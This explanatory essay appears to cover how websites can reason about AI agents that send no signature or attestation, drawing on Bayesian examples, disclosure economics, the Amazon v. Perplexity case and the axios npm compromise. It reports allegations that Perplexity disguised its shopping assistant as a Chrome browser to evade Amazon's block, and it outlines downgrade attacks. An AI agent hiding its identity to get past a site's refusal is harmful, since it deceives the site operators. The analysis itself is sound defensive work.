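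The advice is defensible as a policy while coverage is low. A shop that would approve a refund at a 1% risk of fraud will almost certainly approve it at 1.05%, so it can ignore the difference. The guide also recommends applying a site's existing defaults to unsigned requests, and those defaults come from experience with traffic that was nearly all unsigned. If 1% of that traffic was harmful, 1% was already the right figure for an unsigned request. The shop can consistently keep that figure for unsigned requests and use a lower one for signed requests.

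This stops working as honest agents begin to sign, because the harmful ones stay unsigned. The share of harmful agents in the unsigned group rises from 1% to 16.8% by the time 95% of honest agents sign, even though no agent has changed how it behaves towards the shop. A default set in 2026 could therefore become far too lenient. The shop should remeasure the rate of false claims among unsigned requests periodically, especially after a large vendor starts to sign.

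A later version of specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* leaves out the sentence about trust. It tells sites to keep their existing defaults for unsigned traffic and says that a valid signature does not prove good behaviour. This is more consistent, because if signatures gave no information about harm, neither would their absence. Both versions warn against blocking unsigned traffic by default, because most browsers do not sign their requests and blocking would lock out their users.

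Meunier and Major can use the same defence for their view that a recipient can infer nothing from a missing signature, since they do not claim that a signature shows an agent to be benign. But if a site finds in its own records that signed requests lead to fewer false claims, it has evidence about harm that the protocol does not provide, and the averaging proof applies.

Crocker takes the middle position that an email receiver may reasonably treat unauthenticated mail as having no positive reputation, because there is no reliable identifier to attach one to. An unsigned refund agent has the same disadvantage, and would have it even if the missing signature were no evidence of harm.

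### When the evidence would have been expected

Philosophers have discussed the same problem under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the slogan is false whenever a person is uncertain about the hypothesis, the evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person takes into account everything else they know.

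For the refund agent, the hypothesis is that the agent is honest and the evidence is an attestation. The second condition requires *a* to be greater than *b*. The third is why a shop should ask how an attestation could have gone missing. In Stephens's example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by. If a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, the absence is not evidence, because there would be no tracks either way. A proxy that deletes unfamiliar headers has the same effect. If the shop knows that a claim came through such a proxy, it should expect the signature to be missing whether or not the agent is honest, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

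Stephens also requires that somebody has looked for the evidence. If a shop's software discards signature headers before anyone reads them, the shop sees no signatures from honest or harmful agents, so it learns nothing from a missing one. It also learns nothing from a missing hardware report if the agent sends one only on request and the shop never requested it.

Stephens acknowledges that these conditions determine the direction of the change but not its size. The size depends on how strongly the shop expected the evidence. In the Sherlock Holmes story that Stephens cites, Holmes infers from a dog's silence that the intruder was no stranger. The inference is strong because the dog would very probably have barked at a stranger. If the dog barked at only one stranger in twenty, its silence would be very weak evidence, even if it never barked at anyone it knew.

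A post on the forum LessWrong, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, expresses this mathematically. Let *r* be the strength of an attestation as evidence of honesty, so that honest agents attest *r* times as often as harmful ones and *b* = *a*/*r*. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

(1 − *a*/*r*) / (1 − *a*)

If *r* stays fixed and *a* approaches zero, this ratio approaches 1. With *r* = 20, the ratio is 1.05 at 5% coverage and 19 at 95%. The attestation is equally good evidence in both cases, but its absence matters much only in the second. The slogan is therefore nearly true of AI agents while few sign, but would be misleading if nearly all did.

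### Unknown and shifting rates

A shop rarely knows *a* and *b*, so a figure like 16.8% may be falsely precise. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008) supports this objection by reading the slogan as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence of absence, because objective evidence requires likelihoods that do not depend on the observer's assumptions. Two shops with different guesses about how often thieves attest would draw different conclusions from the same missing attestation, and neither could prove the other wrong.

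The shop can still bound the likelihood ratio without knowing *b*. Since *b* cannot be less than zero, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − *a*). If harmful agents attest no more often than honest ones, it also cannot fall below 1. At 5% coverage, the ratio must then lie between 1 and 1.05, so the shop can ignore a missing attestation without knowing anything more about *b*. At 95% coverage, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 20, so the shop needs data on *b*.

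The shop can estimate *a* and *b* from its hand checks. Suppose it checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims and finds that 990 are honest and 10 are false. If 594 of the honest claims and 2 of the false ones came with an attestation, its estimates are 60% for *a* and 20% for *b*, which give a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2. The first estimate is accurate to about three percentage points. The second rests on ten cases, and a standard 95% interval for it runs from about 3% to 56%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.4. Even this rough range shows that a missing attestation alone should not raise the shop's estimate of the risk from 1% to 20%.

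The rate *b* can also change once thieves learn of the rule. If the shop starts to delay refunds for silent agents, a thief who can register a domain and sign his requests will probably do so, which would make the shop's old estimate of *b* wrong. At 95% coverage, the probability that a silent agent is harmful is 16.8% if no harmful agents attest, 2.0% if 90% of them do, and 1%, the original probability, if 95% do.

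How fast this happens depends on what the attestation proves. A thief who has altered the software will find it much harder to obtain a favourable hardware report than a signature, so *b* should stay lower for hardware reports, unless the thief can commit the fraud with a dishonest prompt alone. The shop should estimate *b* separately for each kind of attestation and repeat the estimate after every policy change. Honest operators can also have reasons to withhold an attestation, and these affect *a*.

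### The comparison class

The rates also depend on which agents the shop counts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that every request from ChatGPT Agent carries a signature. Suppose the shop receives an unsigned request whose headers name ChatGPT Agent. If it compares the request with those from agents in general, at a coverage of one in 30, the missing signature raises a 1% suspicion to 1.03%. If it compares the request with genuine ones from ChatGPT Agent, and assumes that 99% of those arrive with their signatures intact, the likelihood ratio is 100, and a 1% suspicion that the sender is an impostor becomes 50.3%. An impostor might still be harmless, such as a hobbyist's script using ChatGPT Agent's name, so the missing signature is only indirect evidence of harm.

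Mail operators drew a similar distinction in a 2017 discussion on the NANOG mailing list for network operators. One participant treated a valid DKIM signature as a reason for trust and everything else as neutral. Another, Grant, replied that a domain's DMARC record could show whether a signature should be there. That inference is not quite safe, because a message can also pass DMARC through SPF, but a missing signature does mean more when the sender normally signs.

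The shop should use the narrowest class for which it has reliable rates, since a narrower class takes more of the shop's knowledge into account. The drawback is that narrow classes contain few cases. If an operator has sent the shop 12 claims and signed all of them, subjective logic's formula for expected trust, with a base rate of 0.5, gives a coverage of 13/14, or 93%. An unsigned claim in that operator's name then has a likelihood ratio of at most 14. If the operator had sent 1,000 claims and signed them all, the limit would be about 1,000.

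The unsigned refund agent doesn't name an operator, so the shop cannot use this method on it. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that many browsing agents send only a generic browser name. The shop may therefore have to compare such a request with everything that looks like an ordinary browser, including human customers, almost none of whom sign their requests.

A thief can take advantage of this by choosing which class to resemble. With the earlier coverage figures of 90% for cloud agents and 5% for browser agents, and if no thief attests, silence has a likelihood ratio of 10 for a cloud agent and 1.05 for a browser agent, so a thief has good reason to resemble a browser agent. The shop should, as far as it can, assign agents to classes by features that are hard to fake. It should also estimate a separate prior for each class, because thieves who move to the browser class raise the proportion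 of thieves in it.

The 1% prior is an assumption about the class. PPC Land's *ai agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* describes an April 2026 report by HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection. Across more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025, the company found that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half a percentage point. If both rates were well above half a point, roughly half of all automated interactions were malicious. With a prior of 50%, and again assuming that no harmful agent attested, an agent without an attestation would have a 51% probability of being harmful at 5% coverage and a 95% probability at 95% coverage.

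That figure comes from a vendor's own classification and covers every kind of automation on its customers' sites, so it is weak evidence about agents that ask for refunds. The shop's own manual checks are a better source for the prior, but they cover only past customers of one shop.

### Several gaps with one cause

A refund agent may lack a signature, a hardware report and a record of the customer's instruction. Treating these gaps as three separate reasons for suspicion and multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the gaps are independent among honest agents and also among harmful ones.

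Suppose that 80% of honest agents and 40% of harmful ones supply each item. Each missing item then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3. If the shop multiplies the three ratios, it gets 27, which raises a 1% prior probability that the agent is harmful to 21.4%. But if all three items come from one software package, an agent with the package supplies all of them and an agent without it supplies none. The shop has then learned only that the package is missing, so the correct ratio is 3 and the probability is 2.9%.

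In practice the gaps may be only partly connected. The shop should then work out how much each further gap adds, given the earlier ones. If 90% of honest agents without a signature also lack a hardware report, and 95% of harmful agents without a signature lack one too, the missing report multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The two gaps together then have a ratio of about 3.2, instead of the 9 they would have if they were independent.

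Hand checks can reveal that the gaps are not independent. If they were, about 0.8% of honest agents (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would have all three. If the shop finds that close to 20% do, the gaps almost certainly have a common cause. The shop can avoid the multiplication by counting how often honest and harmful agents have all three gaps, then dividing the harmful agents' rate by the honest agents' rate.

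Repeated requests raise the same difficulty, because an agent whose developer has not added signing will send every request unsigned. At 95% coverage, a shop that multiplied the ratio of 20 for each of two unsigned requests would get 400, and a probability of 80%. If signing depends only on the product, the second request adds no evidence and the probability is still 16.8%. An automated scoring system could easily make this mistake by logging every unsigned request as a new event and lowering the agent's score each time.

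## When an agent or its maker chooses to stay silent

So far, the shares of honest and harmful agents that attest have been fixed numbers for the shop to measure. But an operator who holds a report on its agent can often choose whether to send it, and will probably consider what the shop would infer from silence. The best-known result in economics about this kind of choice is that, under certain conditions, everyone with anything good to report will report it, so a listener can safely assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

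### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose a laboratory grades refund agents from 1 to 5 for how well they resist manipulation. The five grades are equally common, and every operator holds a signed certificate of its agent's grade. The operator can show the certificate to the shop or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The shop gives quicker refunds and fewer checks to agents it credits with higher grades, so each grade point is worth $100 to the operator.

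If nobody shows a certificate, the shop expects a silent agent to have the average grade of 3, which is worth $300. The operator of a grade 5 agent can get $500 by showing the agent's certificate, so it does. The agents that are still silent then have an average grade of only 2.5, so the operators of grade 4 agents have a reason to disclose too.

| Grades still silent | Average grade of a silent agent | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
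|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | $200 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | $150 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | $50 |
| 1 | 1 | Nothing |

In the end only grade 1 agents are silent, and their operators get $100 whether they disclose or not. The shop can therefore correctly treat every silent agent as grade 1. Operators who foresee this outcome will disclose at once, so the steps need not happen one at a time.

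The argument has five premises:

- The operator has a certificate. An agent that nobody has graded cannot show one, however good it is.
- The shop knows that the operator has one. Otherwise it cannot tell a withheld certificate from one that never existed.
- Disclosure is free. If it has a price, an operator will compare the price with the gain.
- The shop can verify the grade. Otherwise every operator would claim a 5.
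- The shop is sceptical, meaning that it asks which operators would want to stay silent. If it assumed that silent agents were average, operators of grades 1 and 2 would profit from silence.

### Agents with nothing to disclose

The first two premises are doubtful for AI agents, because many have no signature or hardware report to show. Their operators also cannot easily prove this, since an operator with a bad report would also claim to have none.

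The accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled this situation in 1985, using company managers who may or may not have private information. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding something. Dye found that managers with good news disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent and pass for uninformed.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 refund agents have no certificate but are as good on average as the rest. The other 500 have certificates, 100 at each grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If the operators of agents with grades 1 and 2 withhold their certificates, the shop faces 700 silent agents with an average grade of 2.57. Operators with a 2 are better off silent and those with a 3 are better off disclosing, so no operator has a reason to switch. The unravelling therefore stops at grade 3, and a silent agent might be an untested one that would earn a 5.

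The outcome depends on how many agents have no certificate. If only 100 of the 1,000 lack one, operators of grade 2 agents disclose as well, and the average silent agent has a grade of 1.71. If 950 lack one, the average is 2.97, almost the same as the average for all agents. The second case is closer to the present state of request signing, so deliberate silence by a few bad operators should hardly affect the shop's opinion of silent agents.

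An operator might also avoid learning its agent's grade. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015 working paper, revised 2018) mentions a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers choose not to test their products so that nobody can later demand the results. Similarly, a developer that has never run a safety test can truthfully say it has no results to publish. If testing is cheap and customary, the developer has chosen not to know, and the shop can reasonably hold that against it.

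### Agents for which disclosure is costly

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, investors still know that the manager has information, but disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use what the company reveals. Managers then disclose only news good enough to justify the cost, so more of them stay silent when the cost is higher.

Suppose all 1,000 operators have certificates again, but showing one costs each operator $120. If everyone starts out silent, a grade 5 operator gets $300 by staying silent and $380 by disclosing, so it discloses. Silence is then worth $250, and a grade 4 operator discloses because it gets $280 by doing so. Silence is now worth $200, but a grade 3 operator would get only $180 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The shop should therefore expect a silent agent to be grade 2 on average, not grade 1. If disclosure costs more than $200, even grade 5 operators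 stay silent, and the shop can't learn anything about an agent's grade from its silence.

In Verrecchia's model, the only obstacle to disclosure is a cost that is the same for every agent. If that cost is moderate, the shop can conclude that a silent agent is not among the best. In Dye's model, a silent agent could still be among the best, because some agents have no evidence to disclose.

Adding a signature to a request takes little effort, but once an operator signs regularly, any unsigned request in its name looks suspicious. Jin and colleagues describe a similar idea from a 2011 paper by Grubb, in which a company withholds good news today because, if it disclosed it, it would have to explain its silence later when the news is bad. An honest developer whose signing system is unreliable may therefore prefer not to sign at all.

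Neither model covers developers who set one policy for all the sites their agent visits, as they typically do. The agent's silence towards this shop may therefore have nothing to do with the shop. A small retailer that threatens to treat unsigned agents as the worst kind will probably not persuade a developer to change a product that thousands of other sites accept. Unravelling requires listeners who matter enough to the speaker, and the sites that matter enough to developers are mostly large platforms.

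### What people infer from silence

Jin and colleagues tested the argument in a laboratory with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Disclosure was free and everybody knew that the sender had seen the number, so the first four premises held by design, leaving only the receivers' scepticism to test.

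Senders with high numbers behaved as the theory predicts, but many with low numbers did not.

| Sender's number | Share of senders who reported it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% |
| 2 | 44.5% |
| 3 | Above 80% |
| 4 or 5 | Above 90% |

If unravelling had been complete, all senders with a 2 would have reported it. Many stayed silent because they could expect a higher guess that way. In the sessions without feedback, receivers who saw no report guessed 2.24 or 2.28 on average, depending on whether participants kept the same role throughout. The disclosure rates imply that the average unreported number across all sessions was lower, at below 1.9. In an extra set of sessions with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess was 3.42 and the average unreported number was 2.62.

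When asked afterwards, senders estimated fairly accurately what receivers guessed, on average, when a sender stayed silent. But receivers thought that senders had reported 2s and 3s much less often than they had, so they overestimated how many of the silent cases were 2s or 3s. Carelessness does not seem to explain this error, since receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when the researchers raised the stakes tenfold.

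Guesses improved a great deal in sessions where participants learned the true number after each round. The average guess when a sender stayed silent fell to 1.90 over the whole session. By the last 15 rounds, receivers had almost stopped guessing too high, and senders had moved towards disclosing everything but the worst number. Without immediate feedback, participants learned much more slowly, and when they also kept the same role throughout, Jin and colleagues found no significant improvement. The abstract of the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), keeps the conclusion that many receivers trusted silence too much when they lacked repeated feedback.

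Some evidence suggests that receivers are less trusting than this. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which buyers competed in an auction, and both prices and the quality of undisclosed items unravelled. But they also cite field research on film studios that withhold weak films from critics before release, which found that audiences did not fully infer that these films tended to be worse.

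Like the receivers without feedback, the shop's refund staff may never find out whether a silent agent's claim they approved was false. An automated system trained on their decisions could learn the same leniency, although the experiment did not test this. The shop's random hand checks would supply the missing feedback if the staff or the system see the result for each claim. Totals may help less, because learning in the experiment was much slower from totals than from individual results.

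However, silence in the experiment was always deliberate, and receivers knew this from the instructions. Someone who learned to distrust all silence in that setting would be too harsh on AI agents, most of which are silent for other reasons. The experiment shows that people can underreact to deliberate silence, but it does not measure how they react when they cannot tell deliberate silence from innocent silence.

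### Developers that publish no safety results

A buyer who wants to know whether an agent product is safe usually has to interpret its developer's silence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which describes 30 products as of 31 December 2025, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party results for 23. It documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Of its 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty.

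Silence this common is only weak evidence against any one product. Suppose a buyer thinks that 20% of the 30 products, or six, have a serious safety flaw. Even if all six are among the 25 without internal results, the buyer's estimate for a silent product rises only to 24% (six in 25). The same calculation for third-party tests gives 26%. In general, if a share *s* of all products is silent, silence can multiply the probability of a flaw by at most 1/*s*, which is 1.2 for internal results.

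The buyer should also check whether the developer has been silent or the survey has missed something. The index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" for a confirmed absence. Most of the gaps are marked "None found". The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The chance to make corrections makes an oversight less likely, though a company can also ignore such a request because it receives many.

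The models of Dye and Verrecchia suggest two reasons why unravelling has not led all developers to publish their safety results: some may never have tested the finished agent, and others may fear that a published weakness would help attackers or competitors. A third is that buyers may not penalise silence. Internal results are also hard to verify because they are the developer's own claims. Developers use different tests, so a buyer cannot easily put their results on one scale from 1 to 5. Third-party results are closer to the certificates in the unravelling argument.

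Missing safety information is more telling in some cases than in others. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, but often no safety evaluations. Their developers clearly have the means to run tests, so having no safety results to publish is a weaker excuse, though they may have run only capability tests. Expectations also differ by type of developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards (reports on a model's risks and test results), so a buyer would have good reason to ask questions if one of them released a major agent without one. The same omission would be ordinary for business workflow agents, where 66% of the safety entries were empty.

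### Honest reasons for silence

An honest agent may stay silent to protect its user's privacy. A person who asks a pharmacy's website about medicines might reasonably not want a signature to reveal which AI service they use. Silence for this reason is not evidence of the agent's quality, good or bad.

Trade secrets are another reason for silence. A full account of an agent's software, prompts and tools could help a competitor copy it. But trade secrets don't justify withholding everything, because a verifier can give the shop its conclusion without the details. If a developer refuses even this, it must have some other reason, such as the price or distrust of the verifier.

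The third reason is that the agent will be refused if it declares itself. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is an example. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional AI assistant that can shop on websites. To do so, the assistant sends screenshots from the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next.

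In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the launch. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string (the name a program gives itself in its requests) that would show when a customer had switched on the assistant. Amazon could have used that string to block the assistant.

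Amazon claims that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then resumed it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the assistant. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

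### The rulings in Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is mainly a law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order required Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had obtained. Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

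On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Perplexity itself had to "access" Amazon's computers to violate the federal law. The judges noted that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, and they treated the assistant as a tool rather than a person. They concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the tool's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. They also found that an injunction would harm consumer choice and a new technology, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

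Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with data on Perplexity's own servers. In the meantime, Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

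In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, a federal judge in California removed parts of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). There is no final judgment yet. The appeals court's decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and it did not establish whether a shopping agent has to identify itself.

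Amazon could infer little about any individual purchase from the missing declaration. A customer using Comet to buy batteries and a thief using it with a stolen password would both have arrived without one, because a declaration would have stopped either of them. By Verrecchia's reasoning, nobody discloses when the penalty for disclosure is that high. The omission was better evidence about Perplexity, which had kept its assistant in the store against Amazon's stated wishes. Whether that counts against Perplexity depends on whether customers have a right to send a tool of their choice, which is largely what the two companies disagree about.

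The alleged disguise is a separate matter from the silence, because a request that falsely names another browser misleads the site instead of only withholding information. If Amazon can prove the disguise, it will have evidence of deception without having to infer anything from the silence. But browser names are ambiguous, since many legitimate browsers have long used strings that resemble those of their competitors.

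A site can find out how much of the silence comes from fear of refusal by promising declared agents the same access as undeclared visitors, then counting how many start to declare themselves. Those that stay silent could no longer use fear of refusal as an excuse, though they could still have others.

### When silence without a penalty helps honest agents

The unravelling argument suggests that a shop should penalise silence, since this pushes honest operators to disclose. Seidmann and Stein (2000) make the opposite case for criminal suspects in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*. They argue that the right helps not only the guilty but also innocent suspects who tell the truth and cannot prove it. They were replying to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had argued that it helps only the guilty because an innocent person wants to speak.

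They argue that if a jury could treat silence as a sign of guilt, guilty suspects would invent innocent explanations whenever they thought the police were unlikely to disprove them. Juries would know this and give less weight to every unsupported explanation, including true ones. With a right to silence, fewer guilty suspects lie, because the prosecution can use an exposed lie against them but cannot use their silence. The explanations that juries do hear are therefore more credible.

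Suppose the shop asks agents to explain undocumented refund claims. Of 100 such claims, 80 are honest and 20 come from thieves. If the shop refuses every agent that gives no explanation, all 20 thieves make one up, and 80% of the explanations are true. Now suppose the shop bans anyone it catches in a lie but lets silent agents use a slower route, in which it inspects the returned goods before it pays. A thief might prefer the slower route and hope the inspector doesn't notice that an item is worn. If 15 thieves do this, 80 of the remaining 85 explanations are true, or 94%. A shop that requires 90% certainty could then believe honest customers whom it would otherwise have to refuse.

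This benefit depends on how many thieves choose silence. Seidmann and Stein cite two studies of American police questioning in which 9.5% and about 21% of suspects invoked the right, figures that Bibas also highlights in a critical reply in the *Iowa Law Review*. Seidmann and Stein attribute these low rates to guilty suspects underestimating the distant risk that someone will expose a lie at trial. If only a fifth of the shop's thieves stayed silent, 83% of the explanations would be true, barely more than the 80% if every thief spoke. But Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, presents a formal model of interrogation in which the right can reduce wrongful convictions of truthful suspects, and claims that the best available data are consistent with this model but not with competing ones.

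Seidmann and Stein apply their argument only where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, since otherwise silence would not protect a guilty suspect. They think the argument justifies the rule that allows adverse inferences from silence in civil cases. A shop's decision about a $40 refund looks more like a civil case, because the shop acts on probabilities and a wrong refusal harms the customer far less than a wrongful conviction harms a defendant. Permanently banning a customer's agent from a large platform is a more serious penalty, so the case for not basing it on silence is stronger.

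The argument applies to statements but not to physical evidence. A suspect can lie about where he was but cannot fake the contents of his blood sample, so compelling him to give one does not make anyone else's sample less credible. If the hardware is secure, a hardware report is like the blood sample. When the shop penalises agents for withholding such reports, dishonest operators cannot send false ones instead, so honest operators' reports remain credible.

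A program's own account of its name, purpose or instructions resembles testimony. If the shop refuses every agent that does not state a purpose, nearly all of them will state a plausible one, and the statement will soon be worthless as evidence. A Web Bot Auth signature is harder to fake than such a statement, though a thief can still sign under his own domain. Penalising unsigned requests would therefore bring in more signatures from unknown domains, but a signature in an established company's name would remain as reliable as before.

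## Attacks that work by removing or avoiding evidence

Many services check a signature if a request has one and skip the check if it does not. Suppose the shop refuses every refund claim with an invalid signature but handles unsigned claims as it always has. A thief who cannot produce a valid signature can either forge one or send none, and he will choose whichever works better:

P(thief succeeds) = max[P(paid | forged signature), P(paid | no signature)]

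If the shop pays 1% of claims with forged signatures and 90% of unsigned claims, a thief who knows how the shop works will leave out the signature and succeed 90% of the time. Better detection of forgeries would not lower that rate, because it only stops attackers who supply bad evidence.

A downgrade attack removes or avoids a security check so that the victim falls back to a weaker one. The attacker may sit between two honest parties and delete the evidence one sends the other, or may be the sender and produce no evidence.

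### Downgrades on the web and in email

When someone typed a web address into an older browser, the browser usually sent an unencrypted request first, and the website replied with an instruction to switch to an encrypted connection. An attacker on the same wireless network could intercept that reply, keep the user on an unencrypted page and relay the traffic to the website. The browser had no false certificate to detect because it received no certificate. Email has a similar weakness. A receiving mail server announces that it supports encryption, and if an attacker deletes the announcement, the sending server normally treats the other server as too old to support encryption and sends the message unencrypted.

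Browsers had a related problem with revocation, which is how the issuer of a certificate cancels it, for example after a thief steals the website's private key. For years, most browsers checked with the issuer's server that a certificate was still good but loaded the page anyway if no answer came, a practice known as soft-fail. A thief who could redirect a user to a fake site could usually block this check too, so it was least reliable during an attack. Browser makers chose soft-fail because issuers' servers were sometimes slow or down, and a strict rule would then have cut users off from honest websites.

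The remedy is for the verifier to know in advance that evidence should be present, from a source the attacker cannot alter at the time of the attack. A website can instruct browsers to use only encrypted connections to it for a stated period, such as a year, and browsers that have received the instruction will refuse an unencrypted page. This does not protect a user's first visit, so browser makers also ship a built-in list of such sites. Mail domains can publish a similar policy for senders' servers to store. A certificate can include a requirement that the website supply recent proof that the certificate is still good, so a missing proof counts as a failed check. DNSSEC similarly provides signed proof that a domain does not use signatures, so missing signatures are not accepted without it.

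### The axios compromise

Attackers used the same weakness against software developers on 31 March 2026, when they compromised axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Developers install axios from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. *axios Compromised on npm* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that it is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. Kurmi works at StepSecurity, a security company that was among the first to report the attack.

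*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a chat workspace with the company's branding and what he presumes were fake staff profiles. During a later video meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the campaign to a North Korean group that researchers track as UNC1069.

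The trojan gave the attackers Saayman's npm credentials. Kurmi infers that they used a long-lived access token, a password-like string that lets a program publish packages. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) quotes Saayman saying that the attackers could have taken sessions or cookies from his browser. Either would have let them publish in his name, even though his account had two-factor authentication.

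The attackers also prepared a package called plain-crypto-js, a near copy of a well-known encryption library. They published a clean version on 30 March to give the package some history, and added a malicious installation script 18 hours later. They then published two axios releases that listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency, so npm would install it automatically with axios. Version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and version 0.30.4, for users of an older line of axios, followed at 01:00. The script downloaded a trojan onto the developer's computer and then deleted itself. Kurmi compared all 86 files in version 1.14.1 with those in 1.14.0 and found that only the file listing the dependencies had changed, so a review of axios's own code would have found nothing.

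People posted reports of the attack to axios's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete several of them. Another maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account and could not lock the attackers out, so he asked npm for help. Kurmi estimates from the registry's records that npm removed both versions at about 03:15, when 1.14.1 had been available for 2 hours 53 minutes and 0.30.4 for 2 hours 15 minutes. VentureBeat reports that Huntress, a security company, saw the first infection within 89 seconds of publication and found at least 135 infected systems at its customers. Adventures in Nodeland reports that a build process for OpenAI's Mac apps also downloaded the malicious release, and that OpenAI then replaced the certificates it uses to sign those apps.

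### Which axios releases had attestations

The npm registry can record two kinds of evidence about where a release came from. One is that the release was made through trusted publishing, in which an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub publishes it. The workflow proves its identity to npm with a short-lived credential. The other is a provenance attestation, a signed statement that links the release to its source code and build process.

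Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) and SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reproduce npm's records for the two latest releases at the time. Version 1.14.0 has both kinds of evidence and lists "GitHub Actions" as its publisher. Version 1.14.1 lacks both and lists Saayman's account, with an email address he had not used before. It also has no matching source code tag in the axios repository. The attackers did not need to forge an attestation because npm accepted the release without one. VentureBeat points out that npm had no rule to reject a release without provenance when the project's earlier releases had it.

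Sources disagree on how far axios used these protections. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, writes that the project still had an open request to adopt trusted publishing, and Adventures in Nodeland also implies that axios had not adopted it. Kurmi writes that every legitimate 1.x release used it. VentureBeat reports, based on Huntress's analysis, that the workflow supplied an old token alongside the trusted-publishing credentials, that npm used the token when given both, and that the token therefore authenticated every release. The record for 1.14.0 names a trusted publisher, which contradicts every account except Kurmi's, at least for that release.

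The older line was different. Saayman said during the incident that 0.x releases still relied on a long-lived token, as Datadog Security Labs report. Combining the sources gives this picture:

| Release | Publisher in npm's records | Trusted publishing | Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14.0 (honest) | GitHub Actions | Yes | Yes |
| 1.14.1 (malicious) | Saayman's account, new address | No | No |
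| 0.30.3 (honest) | Saayman's account, usual address | No | Probably not |
| 0.30.4 (malicious) | Saayman's account, new address | No | No |

The record for 0.30.3 lists a personal account. Trusted publishing would have listed GitHub Actions instead, so it was not used for this release. The release could still have had a provenance attestation, because a workflow can attach one while publishing with a maintainer's token, and SafeDep does not show the attestation field for this release. However, the release notes for a later version on the same line, in NewReleases' *npm axios 0.31.0*, list trusted publishing with provenance attestations as an addition, so the 0.30.x line very probably had no attestations before the attack.

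If so, version 0.30.4 was missing nothing that 0.30.3 had. A rule that compared each release only with earlier releases in its own line would have blocked 1.14.1 but not 0.30.4.

### The no-downgrade rule

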